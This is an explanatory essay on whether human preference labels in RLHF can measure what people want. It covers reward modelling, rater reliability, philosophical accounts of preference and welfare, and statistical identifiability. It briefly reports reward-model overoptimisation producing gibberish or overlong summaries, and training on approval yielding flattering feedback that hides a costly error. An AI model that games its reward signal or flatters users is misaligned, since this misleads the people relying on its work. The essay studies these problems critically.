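# Whether human preference labels can measure what people want without an independent standard

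## How preference labels are collected and what measuring with them means

A preference label is a record that a person, when asked to judge, chose one option over another or rated it higher. Companies that build chatbots and similar AI systems collect these labels in bulk. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the choices to train the system towards answers like the ones people chose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Economists similarly value things without a market price, such as a clean river, by asking people what they would pay for them. Both groups treat an expressed preference as a measurement of what someone wants, and usually neither has anything else to check that measurement against.

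### One label, from the prompt to the dataset

Suppose the request, or prompt, is for a letter to a colleague whose father has just died. The developer has a model write two. Letter A is four plain sentences. Letter B fills a page, with a paragraph on how grief changes over time and an offer to help with the funeral. The developer sends both to a rater, the person who gives the labels, who is often a contractor paid by the hour. Developers ask raters to compare letters rather than write one because most people can tell which of two letters is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

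Raters work from instructions, which Nathan Lambert describes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF as detailed documents that the developer and a data vendor agree on and that outsiders rarely see. One exception is the set OpenAI wrote for its InstructGPT model in 2022, which gives pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions also change during a project. Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000 and reports that buyers discard much of the first batches of data while they narrow down what they want.

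*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) is one paper whose rater guidelines are public. Its 16 raters compared pairs of long research reports without knowing which model had written which. They first did a calibration exercise to align their understanding of four dimensions of quality. They then weighed each pair on those dimensions, had to click either "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2", and explained their choice in one to three sentences. The researchers used the explanations for auditing and kept them out of the training data. In the guidelines, they expressly disclaimed any single correct taste and left raters to judge which report was better.

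Interfaces differ in the responses they allow. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This removes any record of how strong a preference was, so a rater who rejected letter A because it was insulting is recorded the same way as one who rejected it with little thought.

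Some raters are users of a product rather than hired contractors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with products that show users two answers side by side and record which one they pick. These users may know more about their own topic than a contractor would, but the developer cannot supervise them, so the paper proposes a statistical model that infers how attentive each user is from their history.

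Say the rater picks letter B. The dataset gains one entry: the prompt, B as chosen, A as rejected.

### From choices to scores

Developers use the dataset to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

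P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the half-trained reward model gives letter A a score of 1.5 and letter B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.368, and 1/1.368 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

But the rater chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.27. Training therefore raises B's score and lowers A's, each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model had given A. If the rater had chosen A, training would have raised A's score and lowered B's in proportion to 0.27. If a hundred raters judge the same pair and 73 choose A, these changes cancel when the gap between the scores is about 1, because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. The gap between two scores is therefore another way of expressing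 how often people choose one answer over the other. Because the reward model is a neural network and not a table, each change also affects the scores of similar letters, which lets the model score letters no rater has seen.

Only differences in score matter. Add ten to both letters, making them 11.5 and 10.5, and the difference is still 1 and the prediction still 73 per cent. A score of 11.5 therefore means nothing taken alone. It does not even tell the developer whether the letter is any good, since two dreadful letters can lie one point apart as easily as two fine ones. (What else the fitted scores recover depends on further assumptions about the people choosing.)

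Some newer reward models, such as the one in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), write out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before giving each a helpfulness score and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also from Nvidia, cites several studies in which models of this type generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. Nvidia trains its model by rewarding it for matching what the paper calls "ground-truth" rankings and scores, which come from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preference labels, from votes cast on Chatbot Arena, and from some synthetic safety data. A more capable reward model may predict the labels better, but it is still trained to match them.

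### From scores to a trained model

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation is a classic early example. Until then, researchers had mostly trained summarisation models to imitate summaries people had written and graded them with ROUGE, which measures overlap with those summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues called both methods rough proxies for quality and replaced them with human comparisons of summaries, so preference labels were introduced as an improvement on an existing standard that few researchers liked.

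OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors who compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI trained a model on their choices, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters preferred summaries from this model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human summaries.

Raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after the researchers controlled for length. The preference for length was not a mistake if the standard is what these raters enjoyed reading, but it may well have been one if the standard is what saves a busy reader time.

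In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to optimise the reward model's score more and more strongly, and asked raters to judge the results. Past a certain point the summaries got worse. One summary, of a post by a 28-year-old hoping to take up gymnastics, was misspelt gibberish with swear words. OpenAI concluded that the reward model is "only a proxy for human preferences". The researchers could discover this because they had the raters' fresh judgements as a standard for the reward model. The only standard for the raters was the researchers' own opinion. In an earlier project, raters had given high marks to summaries the researchers thought average, so this time the researchers tracked how often raters agreed with them. OpenAI warned that such a "gold standard" would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

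### Reliability, validity and an independent standard

Reliability is how far a measurement repeats, across occasions or, for preference labels, across raters. Validity is how far it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable but not fully valid, because it shows 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. The owner can't discover the error by repeating the measurement, but can do so with a 20-kilo test weight, because the scale shows 22 and the owner knows independently that the weight is 20.

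The test weight is an independent standard for checking a scale. For preferences, an independent standard would be a way to find out what someone wants, or what is good for them, without relying on the labels being tested. A rater makes an error when a label differs from some standard, so anyone who claims an error has to name the standard, as the case of the long summaries shows.

The faulty scale, which adds two kilos to every reading, still measures changes in weight correctly, because a constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. The same holds for scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Only differences between scores count, so a rater who is equally too generous to every answer does no damage. The damage comes from errors that favour some answers over others, such as a misplaced liking for length.

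Raters often give a different preference label when they judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten raters judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, but not in the other 24. Ties aside, if what the raters wanted had stayed the same, at least one of the two labels in each of those 24 comparisons must have been wrong, which is at least 24 labels out of 150. The number of errors could be higher, because a rater can also make the same mistake twice. For their tests of models, the researchers kept only the pairs in which raters had called one answer "much better". This is a sensible way to get labels that repeat, but it doesn't establish that those labels are valid. The sample of 75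 comparisons is also small.

A rater can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. It borrows a distinction from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, between a construct (the thing one wants to measure) and an indicator (the thing one records). A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent labels, even a month apart, but those labels will measure informativeness.

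The same authors identify three assumptions developers make when they use labels as measurements: the rater has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions roughly hold when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many everyday comparisons, where one answer is clearly worse, plausibly meet these conditions. The authors' doubts concern judgements about values and other contested matters.

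### Labels that can be checked and labels that cannot

If two models multiply 17 by 24 and one answers 408 and the other 398, a rater who prefers 398 has made an error, and anyone can prove it by doing the multiplication. Programs are nearly as easy to check, as long as someone has written tests that a correct program must pass. The tests may miss a bug, but anyone who suspects one can write another test.

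Developers can even create labels of this sort. The training data for *RightDiff* (2026), a method for building reward models, includes pairs of programs made by planting a bug in one version and removing giveaways such as comments mentioning the error. The developers therefore know which version is broken. The same pool of about 109,000 comparisons also contains HelpSteer3, whose labels record which answer human raters preferred. Both kinds of entry have the same format, with one answer marked as better and one as worse. But a developer could give the program pairs to a rater and count the mistakes, which isn't possible with HelpSteer3.

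Lambert compares two writing tasks. If the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only, a few lines of code can check whether an answer complies. If it asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, no code can determine which poem is better. Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". The condolence letters show that this phrase covers two different situations. Perhaps neither letter is better, and raters simply have their own tastes. Or the grieving colleague may take comfort from one letter and be hurt by the other, in which case there is a right answer, but the rater can't know it because they have never met the colleague.

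### Where developers use human labels in 2026

Human preference labels are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two besides RLHF, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer against a known solution, which suits mathematics and programming. Rubrics are lists of explicit criteria that an AI model marks one by one. They can also be used for open-ended tasks, but they depend heavily on the model that does the marking.

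Nvidia's documents show most clearly how the sources are combined. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia described training first with verifiable rewards, the primary stage of reinforcement learning, then on software engineering tasks, and then with RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), it reported using RLHF as the main method for training a separate "alignment teacher" with strong chat abilities, on data that included newly collected preferences.

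Other companies disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training, and Google (2026) repeated this in a training-data summary for the European Union. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* refers to "human and synthetic reward signals", which may or may not mean comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and material made by vendors and professionals. It does not mention preference labels, which OpenAI may or may not still use.

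People's choices are also used to judge finished models. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used human labels as part of a check on automatic benchmarks. Three human raters and four AI models compared 150 pairs of answers blind, to see whether gains on the benchmarks would also show up in their judgments.

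In Nvidia's recipe, at least, human labels are used mostly to judge what a checkable reward can't, the manner and quality of an answer. There is no answer key for checking these labels. Can they still be valid, as a good scale is? If some are wrong, can anyone tell which, or how many, from the labels alone? And when many raters agree, can their agreement replace an independent standard, or might they share the same error, like bathroom scales from one factory that all read two kilos heavy?

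## What a rater could be wrong about

A woman writes a business plan for a bakery and asks a chatbot to review it. The chatbot shows her two reviews and asks which she prefers. Review A calls the plan inspiring and suggests a livelier opening. Review B begins with minor comments on layout, then points out that she entered one month's rent, £2,000, as the rent for the whole year. Her costs are therefore £22,000 too low, and the £15,000 profit she forecast for the first year should be a loss of £7,000. She enjoys A, stops reading B during the comments on layout, and picks A.

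Is this label wrong? That depends on what it would have to match.

### Five standards for one click

The least demanding standard is what the rater intended at that moment. If she had meant to click B but mixed up left and right, the label would be a slip. She meant to click A, so by this standard she made no error. A developer could easily confirm this by asking her right away whether she meant to choose A.

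Another standard is her settled preference, one she held before anyone asked and keeps across occasions and wordings. If she has always liked encouragement when she starts something new, and would also pick the warm review next week, her click on A is again not an error. It would be an error if she had told her friends for years that she wanted blunt advice and clicked A only because she'd had a bad day. If she has no settled preference about reviews, this standard can't be used to judge her click.

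Another standard is her informed preference, which is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts. If learning about the rent would embarrass her, but she would much rather have known, then the label is wrong by this standard. The standard needs careful wording, because a version of her who already knew about the rent would have no use for review B. The philosopher Peter Railton addressed this problem in "Facts and Values" (1986) by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The informed baker would want the uninformed one to read B.

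Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. Suppose she likes her job and will never open the bakery, so planning it is just a pleasant way to spend an evening. Review A made her happy, while B would have spoiled the evening and saved her no money. If welfare is a matter of how life feels, she chose well. She would have chosen very badly if she had been about to sign a lease.

Finally, a developer can compare the label with written guidelines. A developer who applied instructions like those for InstructGPT would probably mark her click as an error, since A misses the one flaw that would make the plan fail. The developer can count her label as wrong even though she never saw any instructions and so didn't disobey them.

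So, with every fact about her held fixed, the label matches her intention, her settled preference and perhaps her welfare, but not her informed preference or the guidelines. A researcher who reports that raters got a fifth of their labels wrong tells readers very little unless the report names the standard. Different errors also need different remedies, since a confirmation button would catch slips but would not correct the error about the rent.

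### Whether welfare is getting what one prefers

The verdict on her welfare assumed that a happy evening counts for more than the truth about a plan she will never use. Many economists and philosophers would let her decide whether it does. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better to the extent that what she prefers comes about. The theory doesn't need an expert to rank ways of living, and it explains why people with different concerns benefit from different things. It would also make preference labels unusually direct evidence of welfare, because learning what someone prefers would be learning what is good for them.

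The simplest form of the theory has clear counterexamples. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage will be unhappy. Getting what she wants won't benefit her. The theory also overlooks things that would benefit people who don't desire them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet would love it. In a different sort of case, from Derek Parfit, a traveller meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes she recovers. They never meet again, and she recovers years later without his knowing. His preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that this makes his life any better.

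The usual fix is to count only informed preferences. Sobel traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that the better of two options for a person is the one she prefers when fully acquainted with both, moral considerations aside. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Railton and others developed versions of it. If they are right, B was better for the woman in the bakery example after all, because she would have preferred to know about the rent, even though knowing would have changed nothing in her life. Defenders of the theory usually exclude some informed preferences, because otherwise it would imply that nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for someone else's. Sobel concedes that they have had trouble saying which ones to exclude.

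David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) what justifies the move from actual preferences to informed ones. In his analogy, someone who wants to know the time has good reason to maintain their watch, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, maintenance could not make the reading more accurate. The theories Enoch attacked hold that a person's desires *make* things good for her. He argued that their defenders therefore have no reason to replace her actual desires with informed ones, unless they implicitly assume an independent fact about her good that informed desires would detect. He also thought it was not enough that informed desires give more plausible answers, since many theories could do that. He allowed that a philosopher who openly sets out to revise our everyday idea of value, rather than describe it, is in a stronger position.

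Sobel replies that information has a simpler purpose, which is to ensure that people respond to the option itself and not to a false picture of it. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organisers cleanse palates between flavours, make sure the tasters are equally hungry and vary the order. They can do this double-blind, with no view on which flavour ought to win. He also doubts that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to confirm what they already believed would choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

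Sobel's tasting resembles good practice in collecting preference labels, where developers also hide things that might sway the choice, such as which model wrote which answer. But a taster learns nearly everything relevant by tasting, whereas a rater can read two reviews in full without learning what it is like to run a bakery that loses £7,000 a year.

The dispute also affects whether a fully informed rater's label could be wrong about the rater's own welfare. It could not be wrong if informed preference makes things good for a person, but it could be if informed preference is only evidence of what is good.

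In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, not as what makes things good for them. He considers preferences good evidence only when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge well what will benefit them. Preferences depend partly on beliefs, which can be false. People also prefer things for other people's sake, as parents often do. So satisfying a preference may not benefit the person who has it. Still, someone who meets all three conditions will often know better than an outsider what is good for her.

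Hausman's view fits the practice of labelling better than the others do, but it gives us less reason to trust the labels. A contractor who compares two condolence letters isn't choosing for his own benefit, so his label is no evidence of his own welfare. It may be evidence of the bereaved colleague's welfare, if the contractor is a good judge of what comforts people. The woman with the business plan was choosing for herself, but she didn't know about the rent, so her choice may not be good evidence of her welfare either.

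A researcher can check two of Hausman's conditions without a theory of welfare, by asking whom the rater was choosing for and what the rater knew. Good judgement is harder to check, because the natural test is whether the rater's past choices turned out well for them, and this already requires a view of what counts as turning out well.

### Whether a preference can be mistaken at all

Someone might reject this whole discussion on the grounds that there is nothing behind an expressed preference for it to get wrong. This deflationary position is very plausible for some choices. If a man says he prefers vanilla to pistachio, there seems to be no further fact about him to discover, and a friend who told him he was mistaken would sound absurd. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference only while answering the question. Another worry is political: anyone who claims to know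 what the woman "really" wanted gives themselves permission to overrule her. On the deflationary position, her label is more like a vote than a thermometer reading. It counts because she cast it, and it needs no independent standard because it doesn't measure anything.

A vote can differ from what the voter intended. In Palm Beach County, Florida, in 2000, a confusing ballot led many people who meant to vote for Al Gore to vote for Pat Buchanan. A sensible deflationist will admit that raters can make similar mistakes, and say that a rater's preference is what they meant to choose rather than what they clicked.

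Regret is harder to accommodate. If the woman discovers the rent mistake a week later, she'll say that she picked the wrong review, not that her taste in reviews has changed. But a man who liked sweet wine at twenty and dry wine at forty doesn't usually think his younger self was mistaken. People distinguish between changing their tastes and correcting an error, and it is hard to see what that distinction could mean if no preference can be an error.

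The deflationist can answer that regret is just another judgement, made later, in a different mood and with hindsight. In another week she may decide that the praise kept her writing, and be glad she never finished B. The deflationist sees no reason to rank any of these judgements above the others. On this view, the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who changed their labels after three days need not have made an error, because what they wanted may have changed too.

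I think this is a good answer to regret that comes without a reason, but a weaker one when the regret has a reason that others can check. The woman falsely believed her plan would make money, and that belief was part of why the praise in A seemed deserved. Her later judgement deserves more weight because it no longer depends on that mistake, not merely because it came later.

Even so, arithmetic can only show that her belief was false. It cannot determine how much she cares about accuracy compared with encouragement, and someone who knew about the rent might still prefer A. To conclude that her preference was mistaken, we also need her to judge that the rent mattered to her, and that judgement is much like the original label. So the deflationary position seems right about a preference for vanilla but wrong about labels that rest on a false belief about something the rater cares about. Her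 regret doesn't depend on the label, but it is only a partial check because she may still have the same blind spots.

Developers act as if labels can be wrong, which may be some evidence against deflationism. They give raters calibration exercises and discard batches of data they consider poor. These practices would make little sense if a label were correct simply because someone gave it. A deflationist could reply that developers only want repeatable labels, and for some projects that may be true.

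### Objections to preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that something lies behind the label but deny that it is fundamentally a preference. A preference only ranks one option above another, without showing why, and people use the word for several things, including a tendency to choose, a liking and an overall judgement. The researchers propose a model in which people first evaluate options using separate concepts, such as kindness and accuracy, then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and only then decide.

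The woman found A kinder and B more accurate, and she chose A because kindness mattered more to her that evening. A reward model trained on her click has no record of how she weighed the two, so it might predict that she would also like a kind but inaccurate review of her tax return.

Sometimes a person can't rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. A person may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. If the interface then forces a choice, as Anthropic's early eight-point scale did by leaving out a midpoint, the dataset records a preference that the person doesn't have, and neither possible label is correct if a correct label must match a settled preference.

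The same researchers regard informed preference as only a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's values also change through drift, by an act of will, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If the woman did open her bakery and after ten years cared about little else, her values would have changed without her necessarily being better informed, and the informed-preference standard gives no way to decide whether her old or new values count.

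Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend this objection to every attempt to correct preferences. A choice of career over relationships looks the same in the data whether it came from ambition or from social pressure. Economists have proposed leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, and philosophers have proposed correcting for ignorance. But someone has to decide what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice, and the preferences themselves don't determine either answer. This objection is close to Enoch's complaint about why anyone should idealise preferences, but it concerns how anyone could know when to stop.

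They add that nobody can ask about every possible comparison. A researcher must already have some idea of what integrity is to pick the few questions that would show whether a person values it. They propose instead to record what people care about and why, in what they call "thick models of value". They say this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more immediate proposal is to take the written guidelines seriously. They point out that raters in RLHF are mostly judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they would like as users. They argue that labels are useful because they help a model learn those criteria. They would like AI assistants to follow standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people affected. They don't object to learning from preferences in narrow tasks such as buying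 groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost.

This explains how a contractor with no stake in a condolence letter can still label it wrongly. But guidelines need interpreting. OpenAI compared a crowd's rankings of answers with those of a model applying OpenAI's written rules, and the two mostly matched. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that the rules leave much open. It also acknowledged that it had earlier trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The guidelines, at least as this model applied them, were therefore not fully independent of preference labels.

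*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these papers, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 90 per cent treated values as measurable.

The study also relied on raters, with two of its own authors reading each paper. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, but their kappa was only 0.22. (Kappa is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, with a kappa of 0.47, so I would trust the 82 per cent figure more than the 79. The sample also leans towards preferences, because the researchers built it from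 papers citing four well-known works on training models with human preferences or feedback. The figures therefore describe that line of research better than they describe alignment research as a whole.

### How OpenAI describes its target

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI said that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not only their specific instructions. It reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI describes this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

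That could fit several of the five standards, but OpenAI is more specific in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model, which the document now calls GPT, should consider how users might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. For instance, GPT can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So OpenAI uses informed preference to work out what the model should bring up, and leaves the decision to the actual user.

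Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The bakery plan seems to be one of the easier cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, although OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A model that followed the Spec would tell the woman about her rent and let her decide about the bakery. If a developer trained that model on her click, it would learn to write review A.

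## What a set of comparisons reveals about preferences

Developers train on labels from many people. Whether enough labels can reveal what people want depends on what information the labels contain before anyone adds a theory about the people who gave them.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. More labels make the estimate of an identified quantity more precise, but no number of labels can determine a quantity that isn't identified.

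### The share of people who chose each answer

Take the two condolence letters again, the short A and the long B, and add a third, C, which recalls an afternoon the writer spent with the father. If raters compared A with B a hundred times and chose A seventy times, the dataset holds the number 0.70 for that pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the full set of these numbers, one for each prompt and pair of answers, the conditional preference distribution:

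ω(A over B | x) = P(x, A, B) / (P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A))

Here x is the prompt, and P(x, A, B) is the probability that a randomly drawn entry has that prompt, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. The definition requires no assumptions about the raters, so the share is 70 per cent whether they are wise or careless. Any further claim, such as that A is the better letter or deserves a score one point higher, needs an assumption.

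The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers use to turn choices into scores, is one such assumption. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the shares if and only if each answer can be given a positive number h such that the odds between any two compared answers equal the ratio of their numbers. Each answer's score is then the logarithm of its h. This means that odds must multiply, so if people favour A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favour A over C by 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. People might instead favour A over C by only 2 to 1, and then no three scores can reproduce the shares for all three pairs.

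A developer can guarantee a fit by drawing the chosen and rejected answers independently, for instance from one model that writes well and another that writes badly. Pairs made by editing one answer into the other, such as the programs with planted bugs in *RightDiff*, are not independent. This is only a warning sign, because such data may still fit. A dataset with two answers per prompt can't reveal a misfit on any single prompt, because each prompt has only one pair and so no other odds to multiply by.

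### Three letters that no scores can fit

Mia ranks the letters A, B, C from best to worst. Tom ranks them B, C, A, and Zoe ranks them C, A, B. A majority therefore prefers A to B (Mia and Zoe), B to C (Mia and Tom), and C to A (Tom and Zoe). No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, and it arises here even though nobody has made a mistake or contradicted themselves.

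Training still returns scores, and Pukdee and colleagues show that these scores approximate the real shares as closely as any scores can. Training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between the real shares and the predicted ones, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. If the developer asks about every pair equally often, the three letters get equal scores and the model predicts 50 per cent wherever the real share is 67.

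If the developer asks about A and B ten times as often as about the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put A first, C second and B last. The model then predicts that 57 per cent of people will choose A over C, although two thirds of these raters choose C. If the developer had instead asked ten times as often about B and C, B would have come first. The ranking depends on the mix of questions, even though Mia, Tom and Zoe's preferences stay the same.

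The problem may not show in the scores. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues started from shares that a known set of scores fitted exactly, then added three-answer cycles without changing the best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to their target with the cycles as without them, but the predicted shares were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the cycles and 2.8 without. With more data, the error without cycles would shrink towards zero, but part of the error with cycles would remain.

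It is less clear how often this happens with real answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that, with three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. In their model, every rater forms a consistent ranking by picking answers one at a time, with probability proportional to each answer's quality.

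The theorem is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds, because its conclusion holds if there is even one cycle among hundreds of answers. If raters are drawn from a large population that ranks answers in this way, the shares of that population preferring one answer to another obey the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of the population. The theorem is therefore a better reason to distrust a majority vote among three raters than to believe that the public's preferences are cyclic.

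### Three ways to get an even split

A share can also be ambiguous when scores fit it perfectly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what anyone can infer from a single pair when raters are anonymous and have to choose. They suppose that a rater who compares A with B ends up preferring A, preferring B, or having no strict preference. For each rater, let m be the probability that they prefer A minus the probability that they prefer B, if someone could ask them afresh many times. Three numbers then describe the population:

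- μ (mu), the average direction, is the average of m across raters. It runs from −1, when everyone always prefers B, to 1, when everyone always prefers A.
- τ (tau), the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same m, and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- α (alpha) is the share of judgements in which the rater has no strict preference.

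Suppose the interface forces a choice, and raters without a preference choose between A and B with equal probability. Their choices then cancel out on average, so the expected share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so forced, anonymous choices identify only μ. Saravanan and colleagues also show that α can be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|, and τ anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ². If 70 per cent of raters choose A, μ is 0.4, but anywhere from none to 60 per cent of the judgements could come from people with no preference. If none do, τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.84.

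An even split, where μ is 0, is consistent with the most explanations. Perhaps everyone is guessing, and each rater tries to imagine the grieving colleague and forms a definite view that could as easily have been the opposite. The raters may instead fall into two settled camps, one that always wants such letters short and one that always wants them full. Or they may have no preference and click an answer only because they have to choose one.

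| | Choose A when forced | Change their answer when asked again | Press "no preference" if they can | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 0% | Average out the noise |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% | 0% | Find out which kind of letter each user likes |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | Ask for more detail, or record no preference |

A developer who has only the forced choices sees just the first column of figures, which is the same in every row. They could mistake two camps for noise and train one model to please both, when each camp could have had what it wanted. They could also mistake guesses for camps and build user profiles from random answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based only on forced choices, however many are collected, can do better than a coin toss at telling two such situations apart, when judged by the higher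 of its two error rates.

### Asking the same rater twice

The remedy for τ is to put the same question to the same rater again. Two different raters, picked at random, disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One rater asked twice gives different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ/2

A rater's own inconsistency contributes to both terms, so it cancels, leaving only the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. If two raters disagree 50 per cent of the time and a single rater changes their answer 10 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.4 and τ is 0.8.

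Two settled camps describe that result closely but not completely. The raters could form two equal camps whose members pick their own camp's letter about 95 per cent of the time. Alternatively, four fifths of raters could have fixed views, evenly divided, while the other fifth choose at random. That fifth might be guessing or might have no preference, and asking twice can't distinguish the two.

A "no preference" button can reveal α, which is then the share of raters who press it. The repeated question is still needed to tell guessers from members of a camp, since neither would press the button. Saravanan and colleagues tested this on 360 artificial pairs, a third of them suited to each response in the table, with matching values of μ across the three groups. A rule that used only forced choices did about as well as chance, and only repeated questions together with the button recovered all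 three responses. The test confirms the algebra but didn't involve any people.

With human raters, the assumptions could easily fail. The identity requires that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through that rater's lasting traits. Suppose everyone is guessing, but 80 per cent of raters remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent. The other 20 per cent guess again and change their answer half the time, so the developer observes 50 per cent disagreement between raters and 10 per cent within them. That again gives a τ of 0.8, even though there are no camps. A gap between the two questions helps, such as the three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but a longer gap also gives real preferences time to change.

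Fair guessing matters still more, because without it the data may not identify even μ. Imagine that 30 per cent of raters prefer B and the other 70 per cent have no preference but click A because the letter looks tidier. The dataset shows 70 per cent choosing A, although every rater with a preference wanted B. Developers can remove one source of this bias by randomising which answer appears on the left, but they can't randomise which letter looks tidier.

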